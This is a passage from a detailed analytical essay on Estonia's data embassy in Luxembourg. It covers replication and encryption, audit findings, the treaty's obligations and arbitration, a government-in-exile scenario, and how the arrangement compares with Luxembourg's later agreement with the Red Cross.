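With a near-live copy, Estonia would send each change as it happened. If the copy lagged by 30 seconds, the expected loss would fall to less than one entry. Recovery time would improve less. Keeping the copy on running servers would eliminate the loading time, but the other eight hours would remain.

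If an intruder deletes half the register in Tallinn, near-live copying repeats the deletion in Luxembourg 30 seconds later, so Estonia would still need older copies that nobody can overwrite. Estonia can guarantee that no entry is lost only if the servers in Tallinn wait for Luxembourg to confirm each one. Light in a glass fibre covers the 1,563 kilometres in about 8 milliseconds, so each entry would wait at least 16 milliseconds for the round trip, a delay notaries would not notice. But if the line fails, the register must either stop accepting entries or continue without copying them to Luxembourg.

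Transferring the data back to Estonia gets less attention. At one gigabit a second, 10 terabytes would take about 22 hours, and sending drives by courier, which Article 6 allows, would probably be faster. Merging the records is harder than transferring them, because if the servers in Tallinn and Luxembourg both accepted entries for a few hours, the two copies may list different owners for the same house.

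Estonia does not seem to have published how often it actually backs up the data. A factsheet from e-Estonia (2020) describes the datasets only as "regularly backed up". Kolessova's interviews indicate that the data embassy was still mainly a backup in 2023. A former chief technology officer of the Estonian state told her that running live datasets from Luxembourg would require constant synchronisation, which existing capabilities did not allow. A former government chief information officer said that the procedure for collecting and transferring data was not yet ideal.

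### A data centre with no link to the internet

The Luxembourg parliamentary committee's October 2017 minutes and November report both state that the centre would have no link to the internet. Gilles Feith, the head of the CTIE, attended the October meeting, so the statement probably reflected the plans. However, e-Estonia describes the site as capable of running the most critical services, and OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, describes servers that Estonia can use both for backup and for operating services. Those services would need some route to the internet for Estonians across Europe to use them.

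The accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, at least for the early years. Estonia could have sent its backups over a private line between two data centres without connecting the servers to the internet, and the 2018 budget included money for data links. The Estonian descriptions would then refer to what the servers could do in an emergency, once somebody had connected them. Kolessova's interviews support this reading, because live operation was still an ambition in 2023. This is an inference, since no network plan is public.

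If this is right, the reassurance the committee received in 2017 applies only outside a crisis. Once Estonia runs a public service from the room, attackers can try to reach it too, and they would have the most reason to try during the crisis that forced Estonia to switch over.

### What encryption protects

The agreement does not prevent Estonia from encrypting the stored data as well as its communications. If Estonia encrypts the copies before they leave Tallinn and keeps the keys apart from them, a thief, a Luxembourg investigator or a foreign intelligence service that obtains the disks cannot read them. The agreement binds only Estonia and Luxembourg, whereas encryption also protects the copies from other states and from criminals.

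The keys have to survive whatever destroys the data centres in Tallinn. If the only key is kept there, the backup could become unreadable the same day the original is lost. But storing a key in the Luxembourg server room would let anyone who breaks in take both the key and the backup.

Estonia could split the key among several officials using a cryptographic method called secret sharing. It would treat the key as a number *s*, pick two random numbers *a* and *b*, and calculate *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², using arithmetic modulo a large prime. Five officials in different countries would each get one of the values *f*(1) to *f*(5). Any three of them could work out the curve and therefore the key, *f*(0). Any two would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some curve through their two points. Estonia may already do something similar, but public descriptions of the data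 embassy don't cover who holds the keys or where.

Encryption does not protect availability, because a power cut or an intruder who destroys the servers makes an encrypted register as unusable as an unencrypted one.

Encryption also does not fully protect data in use. To look up who owns a house, a server normally has to decrypt the record in its memory, and whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to read it. Some processors can keep memory encrypted while they work, but then Estonia has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A site needs the keys to run services, but not to store backups. Similarly, a site could store an AI model's encrypted weights without the keys, but would need the keys to run the model because the processors use the weights.

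A slower risk for encrypted data kept abroad for years is that somebody copies it now and waits for the encryption to weaken. A large enough quantum computer, for example, could break the public-key methods, such as RSA, that two computers commonly use to agree on a key before exchanging data. The ciphers that encrypt the data itself would hold up much better, but a spy who had recorded the whole exchange could work out the key and read everything sent with it. Estonia does not seem to have published which methods it uses, so outsiders cannot tell how exposed its traffic is.

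Estonia can re-encrypt the disks in Luxembourg with a newer method, but that would not protect any copy a spy had intercepted in transit in, say, 2019. This matters little for the State Gazette, which is public, but more for the population register, which includes children who will still be alive in 2100.

### Tests and costs

No restoration test results appear to have been published, nor any figures for the data embassy's actual cost since the 2018 estimate. The former chief technology officer told Kolessova that Estonia frequently tests the copies, but thought that nobody can really measure the data embassy's effectiveness without "an active crisis". This seems too pessimistic. A ministry could take one register offline in Tallinn on a Sunday morning, start it from Luxembourg and time the recovery. That would not show how the system performs in a war, but it would give a recovery time,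 which the public does not have now.

In 2018, Estonia's National Audit Office found that several of the country's critical databases had significant information security deficiencies and that there was no legal framework for preserving them, according to ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*.

The latest findings are in Riigikontroll's *Märgukiri auditi „Riigiasutuste infotehnoloogia majutusteenused“ tulemuste kohta* (2026), a letter to the minister of justice and digital affairs dated 31 August. The government had promised that critical databases and information systems would be operable outside Estonia by the first quarter of 2027. In June 2026, only 13 of the 122 systems on the critical list were operable abroad, and the auditors concluded that the government could not meet its target. Between 18 and 20 systems needed further development before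 they could run in a cloud. The auditors examined ten ministerial areas, not including defence, and in three of them nobody knew how much hosting abroad would cost. There were also too few IT staff with the right skills.

The auditors' remarks about standards are more relevant to the data embassy. The owners of the critical systems had not set requirements for operating them abroad, such as how quickly they must start or how staff should back up, restore and test them. This is consistent with the claim that Estonia tests its copies, since technicians can check that a file is complete and readable without knowing how soon the service must be running again. But a readable file doesn't guarantee a working service, and without requirements nobody can say whether a test has succeeded.

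Some of the state's IT agencies told the auditors that they compared the costs of hosting options, but none could produce a documented calculation. The ministry also had no central risk analysis for events such as the prolonged loss of a data centre or a break in data connections.

Stanislav Budnitsky calls the data embassy "part global PR, part technical solution" in *Data Embassy*, an essay on the project's politics. One of Kolessova's interviewees agreed that it works as a brand for the Estonian government. There is nothing wrong with that, but Estonia earned the publicity by opening the site and would have earned it even if no register could be restarted there.

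### Whose technology it is

Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru raised a different objection in Internet Policy Review in August 2026, arguing that the most celebrated project in data sovereignty runs on a "distinctly non-sovereign stack". Microsoft helped to show that the Estonian model was technically viable, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported the cloud infrastructure. By this argument, a treaty about a room distracts governments from asking who controls the chips and the cloud software.

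Estonian officials have an answer to part of this. One told Kolessova that Estonia had ruled out private clouds for its sensitive registers because larger countries could use ownership of the data to manipulate a small one. If an American manufacturer stopped dealing with Estonia, the servers it had already sold would keep running until they broke, whereas a cloud company could close Estonia's account within hours. Nighat's list is also incomplete. Microsoft's trials concerned Azure, while the Luxembourg room contains servers that Estonia owns. e-Estonia's list of partners for the government cloud includes two Estonian firms, Cybernetica and OpenNode, and two Swedish ones, Ericsson and Telia. Dell EMC is the only American company on it.

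The objection is stronger for the hardware. Estonia does not make processors or disks, so an export ban would gradually degrade the site as parts failed. This is probably tolerable for a backup of state registers, because ordinary servers are easy to replace from another supplier, but the specialised processors that large AI models need come from far fewer companies.

### More than one room

Estonia's newer plans rely much more directly on American cloud companies. *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026), the Italian version of a Politico article, describes a strategy that officials call *hukukindlus*, roughly the ability to withstand catastrophe. The government is developing applications that can run on Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and its own state cloud. It is also moving systems to the Luxembourg site and other places in Europe.

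Tõnu Grünberg, a former ministry official who helped design the strategy, said of the change of aim, "Now we want to remain online under any circumstances" (as translated in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (2026)). Allan Allmere, an adviser at the ministry, described the Luxembourg backup as the answer to an earlier problem, how to make sure the state did not lose its data. The next problem is how to keep the state working with those data during a crisis. He added that the data must also remain readable decades from now, which is a separate problem, since a perfect copy is useless if no surviving program can open it.

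Depending on one room is risky, however well the host protects it. Inviolability restrains Luxembourg's police and courts, but it does not protect against fire or missiles. In March 2026 drones hit Amazon data centres in West Asia, as Nighat recounts, and in October Ukraine struck three data centres of the Russian company Yandex, according to Cerulus and O'Regan. Estonia's planners saw this problem from the start, and according to Kolessova their original design had three sites, two in Europe and one outside it. Relying on one supplier carries a similar risk. On 12 November 2026 an outage at Microsoft affected companies and governments around the world, and a second copy on Azure would have been little help to a state whose first copy was also there.

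The additional sites have weaker legal protection. Nothing published suggests that Estonia has an agreement like the one with Luxembourg for its space on Azure or Amazon Web Services. It is a customer there, under contract with a company that must obey the law of its own state. This may not matter much for encrypted backups if Estonia keeps the keys and has other copies. It matters more for live services, because their data must be readable on the company's machines and the company could suspend the services.

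According to Microsoft's 2017 account, Estonia could legally back up only non-sensitive data, such as the State Gazette, in a public cloud. The new strategy covers all critical services, so someone has to decide which may run on a foreign company's computers and which must stay on servers the state controls. In August, Riigikontroll found that the ministry had no criteria for this decision. Each authority was choosing for itself among the data embassy, Azure and Amazon Web Services.

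## What Luxembourg must do, and what happens when the agreement ends

Estonia has a treaty with Luxembourg, not just a customer's contract, and it obliges Luxembourg to do certain things as well as to stay out of the premises. A server room that police may not enter is of little use if the power is off or guards turn Estonian engineers away. The duties to act are in Article 2 (the premises), Article 4 (guarding them) and Article 6(6) (restoring communications). They are vaguer than the prohibitions, and enforcing them could take months.

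### Rent, guards and repairs

Under Article 2, Luxembourg must provide the premises "in full working condition" and give Estonia's authorised representative access to them. Estonia pays a lease cost agreed between the CTIE and the Estonian economics ministry. The treaty does not specify the rent, minimum levels of power or cooling, or hours of access. Those details belong in the confidential lease, so outsiders cannot tell how long a power cut would have to last before Luxembourg was in breach.

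The lease also has its own end date. Kolessova's interviewees told her that it originally ran for five years and that the two governments had extended it by early 2023. The treaty runs until one side ends it. If the lease expired and the two authorities could not agree on a new rent, Luxembourg would still owe Estonia a working room, but with no agreed rent. If Luxembourg wanted Estonia out, it might find it easier to demand an absurd rent than to give notice. Estonia could reply that Luxembourg must negotiate in good faith, and would probably be right.

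Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021 and got slightly more than Estonia did. Foreign minister Asselborn (2022) submitted the agreement to the Luxembourg parliament in *Projet de loi 7957*. Luxembourg must give Monaco six months' warning before it sells the premises or changes their manager, except in urgent cases. The Estonian treaty has no such clause, although Luxembourg controls the building only through a majority stake in LuxConnect, and a future government could sell that stake.

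Article 4 requires "all appropriate measures" to protect the premises against intrusion or damage. Measures count as appropriate if they match the protection "offered to the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg", which presumably means the protection Luxembourg gives its own government's facilities. The protection owed to Estonia therefore depends on how well Luxembourg protects itself, and would fall if Luxembourg cut its security budget. The standard also doesn't account for the possibility that Estonian data attract more dangerous enemies. Russian intelligence, for example, presumably cares more about Estonia's population register than about Luxembourg's.

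Luxembourg's government gave its parliament a firmer reading of Article 4. According to the explanatory memorandum in the Chambre des Députés file, the article guarantees that the building and the premises meet NATO's physical security standards. This reading would be better for Estonia because Luxembourg cannot lower NATO's standards by itself, but the treaty doesn't mention NATO. An arbitrator could treat the memorandum as evidence of what Luxembourg thought it had promised, though it carries less weight than the treaty, which both governments signed. The guarantee described in the memorandum also covers only physical security, so it would not help against an intruder on the network.

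On either reading, Luxembourg promises to take measures but does not guarantee that they will work. If a burglar gets past guards who meet the standard, Luxembourg has still fulfilled its promise.

If "force majeure" interrupts communications, Article 6(6) gives the premises the same priority as diplomatic missions. After a storm that brings down lines across the country, for example, repair crews would treat the Estonian line like an embassy's. Monaco's line gets the same priority as Luxembourg's own government services, which is probably higher.

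The treaty defines force majeure narrowly, as an unforeseeable event that neither government caused through error or negligence. If a CTIE technician misconfigured a router, the priority clause would not apply, although Luxembourg might then be in breach of Article 2. A Russian attack that both governments had predicted for years is arguably foreseeable, so the clause might not cover that either. A sensible tribunal would avoid a reading under which the clause fails in the crisis that Estonia built the data embassy for, but the drafters could have ruled that reading out. The clause also sets no time limit, so Estonia could be first in line for repairs and still wait a week.

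### Why Luxembourg would keep its word

Luxembourg agreed to host the data embassy to build its reputation. The rent is too small to be the motive, since Estonia budgeted only about €236,000 a year for rent and data links together. In 2014 Luxembourg's government adopted a strategy called Digital Lëtzebuerg, partly to make the country a centre of digital trust in Europe or even the world. The Chambre des Députés' *Rapport de la Commission des Affaires étrangères et européennes* (2017) describes hosting a foreign state's data as a sign of trust. It discusses the Estonian project alongside the European Commission's data centre, which had moved from Brussels to Betzdorf and opened in December 2016.

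The committee's discussion on 13 October 2017 was short, and the longest recorded part was about whether the bill's title should be in French. Members also heard about the benefit to Luxembourg's reputation, and learned that the CTIE had enough capacity and that the work needed little office space. According to the minutes, states keep data abroad mainly for better hosting capacity and infrastructure. The minutes record no discussion of an Estonian government in exile, or of what Luxembourg would do if two governments claimed the same servers.

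Reputation is nonetheless a good reason to expect Luxembourg to keep its commitments. A host that betrays one foreign tenant risks losing the others, and Monaco's arrival gave Luxembourg more to lose. But this deters Luxembourg only if other tenants would find out. If it secretly let an ally's intelligence service copy the disks, its reputation might not suffer.

Luxembourg lacks a more traditional incentive to protect the data embassy. States protect foreign embassies partly because they want the same treatment for their own embassies abroad. Luxembourg has no data embassy in Tallinn, so Estonia could not retaliate in kind.

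Shared membership of the European Union and NATO partly makes up for this. If Luxembourg's government seized Estonian servers, its ministers would soon have to face Estonian ministers in Brussels, where Estonia's vote matters. As a NATO ally, Luxembourg also has its own interest in the Estonian state surviving an attack. But a war in which Estonia needed the servers would probably involve Luxembourg too. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Estonia’s Digital Embassies and the Concept of Sovereignty* (2019) reports an Estonian hope that data embassies will deter attackers, because striking one could cause an incident with a third country. A country that hosts one therefore takes on some of Estonia's risk.

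Luxembourg also has unusually few conflicting incentives when it hosts Estonia's data. Nobody outside Estonia has a claim to its land register, so a friendly government is unlikely to ask Luxembourg to hand it over. A copy of closed model weights could put Luxembourg in a worse position, because the developer's state might want the weights back and might also be an ally of Luxembourg.

### How Estonia chose its host

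In the OECD case study, Estonia calls trust between the partners the most crucial element of the project, including trust between the technicians and lawyers on each side. All five of Kolessova's interviewees said that the choice of host involved several kinds of considerations, and most stressed that the host must be friendly. Two mentioned shared membership of organisations such as the EU and NATO. An employee of the Estonian foreign ministry wanted the host's government to own all or most of the data centre. Other requirements were good connections, a Tier 4 centre, a low risk of natural disasters and a distance of at least 250 kilometres from the primary site. Luxembourg is more than 1,500 kilometres away.

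It is unsurprising that Luxembourg met the criteria, since most of the interviewees had helped to create the data embassy and were describing the criteria years after the choice. One interviewee said that Britain had been the first intended location and that technical and bureaucratic complications slowed the project until it fell through. Britain was a NATO ally with good data centres, and in 2016 it was still in the EU. A host can therefore meet the political and technical criteria and still not deliver an agreement, so the willingness of Luxembourg's officials looks more important than the list of criteria suggests.

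The foreign ministry employee also mentioned the risk that relations with a host can worsen unexpectedly. Estonia announced in 2021 that it planned a second data embassy, and the interviewees expected it to be outside Europe, to test the idea in a different political setting. By 2023 the selection had paused for a reason the interviewees did not disclose. A host outside Europe would be a harder test of the treaty, because Estonia could not rely on the EU to put pressure on the host and might have only the treaty's text and the host's reputation to rely on.

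### Eight quiet years

No dispute between the two governments or breach of the agreement seems to be publicly known. Kolessova mentions none up to 2023, and Estonia was still adding systems to the site in 2026. The lease was also extended, which suggests both sides were content.

Eight calm years without an open breach are weak evidence of how Luxembourg would behave in a crisis, because a reliable host and an unreliable one would behave in much the same way while nothing was at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that Estonia was 90 per cent sure in 2018 that Luxembourg was reliable, that a reliable host never breaks the agreement openly, and that an unreliable one has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any calm year. The chance that an unreliable host gets through eight calm years without an open breach is then 0.98⁸, or about 85 per cent. By Bayes' rule, Estonia's confidence should now be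 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.85), or about 91 per cent, roughly one percentage point higher than in 2018.

The former chief technology officer whom Kolessova interviewed saw the absence of a major digital crisis since 2018 as a good sign that the data embassy is effective. This seems mistaken, because a backup in Luxembourg does not prevent cyberattacks or power cuts in Estonia. Their absence is therefore not evidence of whether the backup works.

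### Arbitration by the calendar

If Luxembourg stopped admitting Estonia's representative, Article 8 would require the two governments to first try to settle the matter by negotiation or another agreed method, with no time limit. If that failed, either could request arbitration by a three-member tribunal. The table assumes that Luxembourg receives Estonia's request on 1 March.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
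| 1 March | Luxembourg receives the request |
| By 1 May | Each government appoints one arbitrator, and these two choose a president who is a national of neither country |
| From 1 June | If an appointment is still missing, either government may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make it |
| No deadline | The president of the Court makes the appointment |
| No deadline | The tribunal adopts its rules, hears the case and gives a final and binding decision |

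If the president of the Court is Estonian or Luxembourgish, or cannot act, the task passes to the vice-president and then to the next most senior eligible judge. A government that refuses to appoint anyone can therefore delay the tribunal by three months but cannot block it, which is the main strength of the clause.

The three-month wait for a missing arbitrator (92 days) is more than 160 times as long as the roughly thirteen and a half hours Estonia needed to restart a register from Luxembourg in the earlier illustration. During that wait, a register with 50 new entries an hour would miss about 110,000 of them. Two cooperative governments could appoint a tribunal within days, but a host government that has just denied the other state access to its data centre has little reason to hurry.

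Courts often deal with this problem through interim measures, orders that apply until the final decision, such as one to let the engineers back in. The agreement does not expressly give the tribunal this power. The arbitrators adopt their own procedure and could probably include it. But they cannot order anything until they are appointed, and the president of the Court can only appoint them. Estonia could perhaps ask a Luxembourg judge for an urgent order instead, but it had wanted a treaty to avoid the host's courts.

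EU law could cause further delay. Article 8 makes it part of the law that governs the agreement, and the EU's treaties forbid member states to take disputes about those treaties to outside tribunals. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken this rule by taking Britain to arbitration over a nuclear plant at Sellafield. A dispute about access to the data centre might not involve EU law, but a government that wanted to delay could still raise the objection. Monaco is outside the EU, so it does not have this problem.

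Monaco and Luxembourg also have a joint commission that meets once a year, or whenever either side asks, and must try to settle a dispute before it goes to arbitration. The deadlines for appointing arbitrators are the same as in Estonia's agreement. If the losing side does not comply with the decision, the other may take compensatory measures, up to suspending all or part of the agreement. This remedy favors Luxembourg as the host, because it could threaten to suspend the protection of Monaco's data, while Monaco would gain very little by suspending it.

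Arbitration can settle a dispute about rent or establish afterwards who was at fault, but it is too slow for a state that needs its population register within a day. That state needs another copy somewhere else.

Changing the agreement is no quicker. Under Article 9, both governments must agree in writing and complete their constitutional procedures, and the amendment takes effect thirty days after the last notification. The original agreement took almost eleven months to enter into force after it was signed, in peacetime and with hardly any opposition. If an occupation prevented Estonia's parliament from meeting, amending the agreement might be impossible, so the text should already include anything a government in exile would need.

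### Two years' notice

Either government may end the agreement under Article 10 by giving 24 months' written notice, and it need not give a reason. All the protections continue during that period, so even a newly hostile government in Luxembourg would be bound by them.

Two years may not be enough for Estonia to set up a replacement. The original project took about 31 months, from the memorandum of November 2016 to the arrival of the first four databases in June 2019. A second attempt should be faster, because Estonia now has a treaty to copy and engineers who have done it before. But it would still have to find a willing host, negotiate an agreement, get it approved by two parliaments, and install the servers, all in less time than the first project took.

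Monaco accepted only 12 months' notice. It had signed a declaration of intent with Luxembourg in December 2018, and the law approving their agreement appeared in Luxembourg's official journal four years later.

When the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the archives, equipment and licences only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it is "not possible to identify" that representative, Luxembourg must protect them as it protects its own archives, and may pass them on only to "a legal representative of the Republic of Estonia". The drafters evidently considered that Estonia might one day be unable to send anyone, but they did not define "legal representative" or say what Luxembourg should do if two people claimed the role.

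### Two governments, one server room

Suppose Russia occupies Estonia. The elected government escapes to Brussels and asks Luxembourg for access to the servers so it can keep running the population register. In Tallinn, the occupiers install an administration that calls itself the government of the Republic of Estonia. It names a new authorised representative, gives notice to end the agreement and asks for the disks.

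All these rights belong to the Republic of Estonia, but the agreement has no rule for deciding who acts for the state. Under Article 10, Estonia names its representative "through diplomatic channels", so Luxembourg would have to decide which diplomats represented Estonia. In practice, this means deciding which authority to recognise as the country's lawful government. If Luxembourg recognises the government in Brussels, the letters from Tallinn have no effect and the existing representative keeps access. If it recognises the administration in Tallinn, the same articles oblige it to admit the occupiers' engineers and, after 24 months, to give them the servers.

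Arbitration would not solve this. Only Estonia or Luxembourg can request it, or ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill an empty seat on the tribunal. The president might receive letters from two governments that each claim to represent Estonia, and face the same question as Luxembourg.

Estonia's government in exile would probably win a dispute with an occupier over the data embassy at first. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that the exiled governments of Belgium and the Netherlands could sign treaties during the Second World War because the Allies recognised them. It expects Estonia's membership of the UN, NATO and the EU to secure similar treatment. By contrast, no state recognises the Tibetan administration in India as Tibet's government. International law also requires states not to recognise the seizure of territory by force as lawful. Luxembourg had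 its own government in exile during that war and seems very unlikely to side with an occupier in the first year.

The twentieth year is harder to predict. Sweden and the United States both held Estonian property when the Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940. Sweden gave the Soviet authorities the gold that Estonia had deposited in Stockholm, while the United States froze Baltic assets and continued to recognise Estonia's diplomats. According to Kolessova, Luxembourg recognised Estonia in 1923 and again in 1991, so Estonians have reason to consider seriously what it would do if another state claimed their data.

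Luxembourg's courts would probably not overrule their government on who governs Estonia. When two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank claimed its gold at the Bank of England, the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that British courts had to accept their government's recognition of Juan Guaidó as president. A Luxembourg court would apply its own law, but would presumably be just as reluctant to contradict its foreign ministry.

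As a small country under pressure from Moscow, Luxembourg might also be tempted to avoid choosing between the claimants. It could declare that it cannot identify Estonia's representative and keep the servers safe until the situation is clearer. But the clause about an unidentifiable representative applies only after termination. While the agreement is in force, Article 2 entitles Estonia's representative to access, so shutting out both claimants would deny the genuine one that right. It would also defeat the purpose of the data embassy. In the Georgetown essay's scenario, an exiled government still registers births and collects taxes online, which it could not do with the servers in safekeeping.

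The occupiers might not need to name a new authorised representative. They could take over the existing one if it is an agency in Tallinn, or, if it is a person, arrest that person and dictate a request. Luxembourg would then receive a formally correct letter from the right sender. Estonia could guard against this by naming a representative who lives abroad, with an agreed order of successors, and by telling Luxembourg in advance to ignore instructions from occupied territory. The treaty permits these precautions but does not require them. Monaco has promised to tell Luxembourg promptly who should receive its data if its usual authorities can no longer be identified, but that only helps if Luxembourg knows which letter really comes from Monaco.

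A disputed election or a coup might be harder for Luxembourg to handle than an occupation, because both claimants could be Estonian and both could cite the constitution. Luxembourg's allies might also disagree, leaving it without an obvious lead to follow.

If Luxembourg gave the encrypted disks to the occupiers while the government in exile held the only keys, the occupiers could not read them. The government in exile would also lose access to the data unless it had kept another copy.

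### What outlasts the agreement

Only the handover rules in Article 10 clearly survive termination. Under them, Luxembourg may give the property only to Estonia's representative. If it cannot identify one, it must look after the property as it would its own archives.

The agreement does not extend the other protections beyond its end. Estonia could argue that the data remain inviolable because Article 10 still classes them as archives. It could add that a duty to hand the disks "only" to its representative rules out giving them to a bailiff. The second argument is fairly strong against seizure, but weaker against a court order to copy the data and leave the disks in place, because nobody would be handing over the disks. The Vienna Convention is clearer, since Article 45 requires a host to respect and protect a mission's premises and archives even after the two states break off relations or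 go to war.

Protection as an archive may also mean little more than storage. Luxembourg would have no stated duty to keep the servers running, replace failed disks or maintain the data link. A paper land register can still be legible after thirty years in a storeroom, but a hard drive cannot be relied on to last that long. There is also no deadline for the handover. Monaco's agreement at least requires Luxembourg to return everything complete and in its original state. If either government gives notice, Estonia would be wise to empty the room within the 24 months, while it is still off limits to Luxembourg's police and courts.

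## What Luxembourg's agreement with the Red Cross added

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disclosed in January 2022 that hackers had broken into servers holding personal data from its humanitarian work. It works in war zones and prisons, so a leak can endanger its staff and the people it helps. On 27 January it signed a memorandum with Luxembourg, and on 1 June the two signed an agreement on an office and server space there. The agreement entered into force on 5 September 2023.

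The drafters took several definitions and clauses from the Estonian agreement, so comparing the two shows what Luxembourg was willing to add five years later. Some additions, such as those on taxes and car registration, have little to do with servers and were included because the Red Cross wanted the status of an intergovernmental organisation.

Raab-Gray, a lawyer at the Red Cross's Luxembourg office, and Marelli, the head of the Red Cross's data protection office, wrote the main legal analysis. They tend to read the agreement broadly, which favors their employer, and no court seems to have tested their readings. The agreement's text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l'Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), the bill that approved it.

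| | Estonia, 2017 | Red Cross, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Those Estonia owns and uses to store data | Those used to store or process data, including rented ones |
| Data | Data stored in the premises | Data the Red Cross owns, uses or holds, wherever they are |
| Site | Space provided by Luxembourg | Space provided by Luxembourg or rented from a local company |
| Level of protection | The same as for "the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg" | The same as for Luxembourg's own data centres, but only if Luxembourg provides the site |
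| People | No immunity | Limited immunity for staff and contractors |
| Notice to end the agreement | 24 months | At least 6 months |

Unlike the Estonian definition of machines, the new one clearly covers rented servers. It also mentions processing, which makes clear that the site is not only for storage. A state that wanted to run an AI model on rented processors would do better to copy the new definition.

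### Interference from a distance

Luxembourg promised not to interfere with the Red Cross's premises, property or archives "by cyber means". This restricts Luxembourg's own authorities, for example by barring police from hacking into a server they may not physically access. The agreement doesn't define "cyber means", but Raab-Gray and Marelli take it to cover anything the state does remotely to the data or machines, including surveillance.

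The Red Cross agreement introduces its ban on hacking with "in particular" in Article 4 and "including" in Article 6, so both articles treat hacking as one example of the interference that inviolability already forbids. Luxembourg would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that the 2017 Estonian agreement, which has no explicit ban, left hacking out and that the ban was added only for the Red Cross.

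The words "wherever located" make a bigger difference. Estonia's data are inviolable while they are stored in the premises, so it is unclear whether a stolen drive or a server sent away for repair would still be protected. The Red Cross's archives stay protected in both cases, and on a supplier's computers. But the agreement binds only Luxembourg, so if the stolen drive turned up in another country, the Red Cross would have to rely on whatever that country had promised it.

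Article 7 of the Red Cross agreement makes data in transit inviolable and bans interception. Estonia's agreement similarly bars Luxembourg from compromising the confidentiality of any communication "of the premises". The Red Cross's clause also covers traffic that other companies handle for the Red Cross in Luxembourg. If a cloud company copied Red Cross files from one Luxembourg site to another, the transfer would be protected even though it never passed through the Red Cross's own server room.

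Article 8 forbids Luxembourg to let anyone use the Red Cross's confidential data in legal proceedings without the Red Cross's written consent. Estonia's agreement doesn't expressly forbid such use. Luxembourg might be less willing to make a state the same promise, because the Red Cross clause rests on a privilege of non-disclosure that, according to that agreement's preamble, no other body has under international law.

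The Red Cross also follows its own data protection rules instead of the EU's. The same arrangement would be of little use to Estonia, which has to apply EU law at home anyway, but a depositing state outside the EU might want it.

### Rented space and hired engineers

The Red Cross may rent space from a local company and still have an inviolable data centre, which makes it less dependent on Luxembourg's own facilities. The protection belongs to the Red Cross and does not extend to the landlord's other business.

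A commercial site has weaker physical protection. Luxembourg promises to guard only a data centre that it provides. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli, this is because it may not be able to protect a commercial one as well. As in the Estonian agreement, the rule on entry applies only to people exercising public authority, so only the lease restricts the landlord's technicians.

Shared servers are harder to protect than a locked room. Raab-Gray and Marelli think that servers reserved for an organisation could count as its premises, but that servers shared with other customers probably could not. The data would be inviolable archives in both cases. If Luxembourg police had a warrant for a suspected fraudster's files, and some Red Cross files were on the same disk, the police could probably enter the hall, but taking the whole disk would mean seizing inviolable archives. They would have to ask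 the company to copy only the suspect's files.

A Luxembourg judge could also summon an engineer who maintains Estonia's servers and ask what is on them. But under Article 16 bis, a judge may not make the Red Cross's contractors give evidence about their work for it, and the police may not arrest them over that work. The protection also covers employees of a company that the Red Cross hires, and it continues after the contract ends. It does not cover traffic offences, and the Red Cross can waive it.

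The Red Cross must tell Luxembourg's foreign ministry the names and functions of these contractors. That is easy for three visiting engineers but hardly practical for a cloud company whose support staff change every week. The agreement does not make immunity depend on being listed, though an unlisted engineer might have trouble convincing a judge that they are immune. The immunity applies only in Luxembourg, so a court in Seattle could still question an engineer who lives in Seattle.

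### When a supplier holds the data

If a company stores data for the Red Cross, someone might argue that the files are now the company's records, not the Red Cross's archives. Article 6 covers data that "belong to, are used or held by" the Red Cross. This wording is broad, but it does not settle when data stop belonging to the Red Cross.

In *Hacking international organizations*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2022) propose a test based on control. An organisation's data remain part of its archives if it can, for example, "access, modify and delete the data or transfer it to another actor". They lose that status if the organisation passes them on and gives up control. Raab-Gray and Marelli read this as not requiring exclusive control, so ordinary cloud storage would pass. The test appeared in the Red Cross's own journal, although Buchan and Tsagourias are university academics.

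They build on a case about an embassy's papers, the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018). In 2010 Britain created a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, whose inhabitants it had removed about forty years earlier. Olivier Bancoult, who represented the islanders, argued that the reserve's real purpose was to stop them from returning. His best evidence was a cable from the American embassy in London about a meeting with British officials. WikiLeaks had obtained the cable, and two newspapers had published it. The British government objected that it came from the embassy's inviolable archives.

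The judges unanimously held that the lower court should have admitted the cable, though most of them thought it would not have changed the result. The embassy had sent the cable to Washington and elsewhere, and the copies there belonged to the departments that received them. The British government could not show that the leaked copy had come from the embassy.

Lord Sumption said the test is whether the embassy's staff control a document, regardless of who wrote it or where it is. They can control access to an electronic file themselves or through restrictions they set when they send it to someone else. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lady Hale added that a confidentiality marking can count as such a restriction. By then, however, too many people had handled the cable for the marking to help.

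The two versions of the control test can give different answers. If a cloud company locks the Red Cross out of its account over a disputed bill, the Red Cross can no longer read, change or delete its files. On a strict reading of Buchan and Tsagourias's test, the files would then lose their protection. That would be a bad result, because a creditor or the police might try to get them. Lord Sumption's version works better here because it would keep the files protected, since the company still holds them on the same terms as before. Buchan and Tsagourias might well agree, since they give reading, changing and deleting files only as examples of control.

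Raab-Gray and Marelli also rely on the Tehran hostages case, arguing that if control had to be exclusive, the International Court of Justice could not have found Iran in continuing breach over the papers that militants had taken. But the embassy had no control over those papers, so the case doesn't show that shared control is enough.

The Tehran case fits better with another rule in Lord Sumption's judgment. If outsiders obtain an archive without permission, the host's courts must still treat it as confidential, because otherwise a thief could destroy the protection. Protection therefore depends on what terms the owner set, if it handed the data over, or on whether it had agreed, if somebody took them.

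This protection against use in court ends once the contents are freely available to the public, which was the other reason the judges would have admitted the cable. That should not allow a host to seize a server just because its contents are public. Anyone may read Estonia's State Gazette, for example, but Estonia still needs an unaltered working copy.

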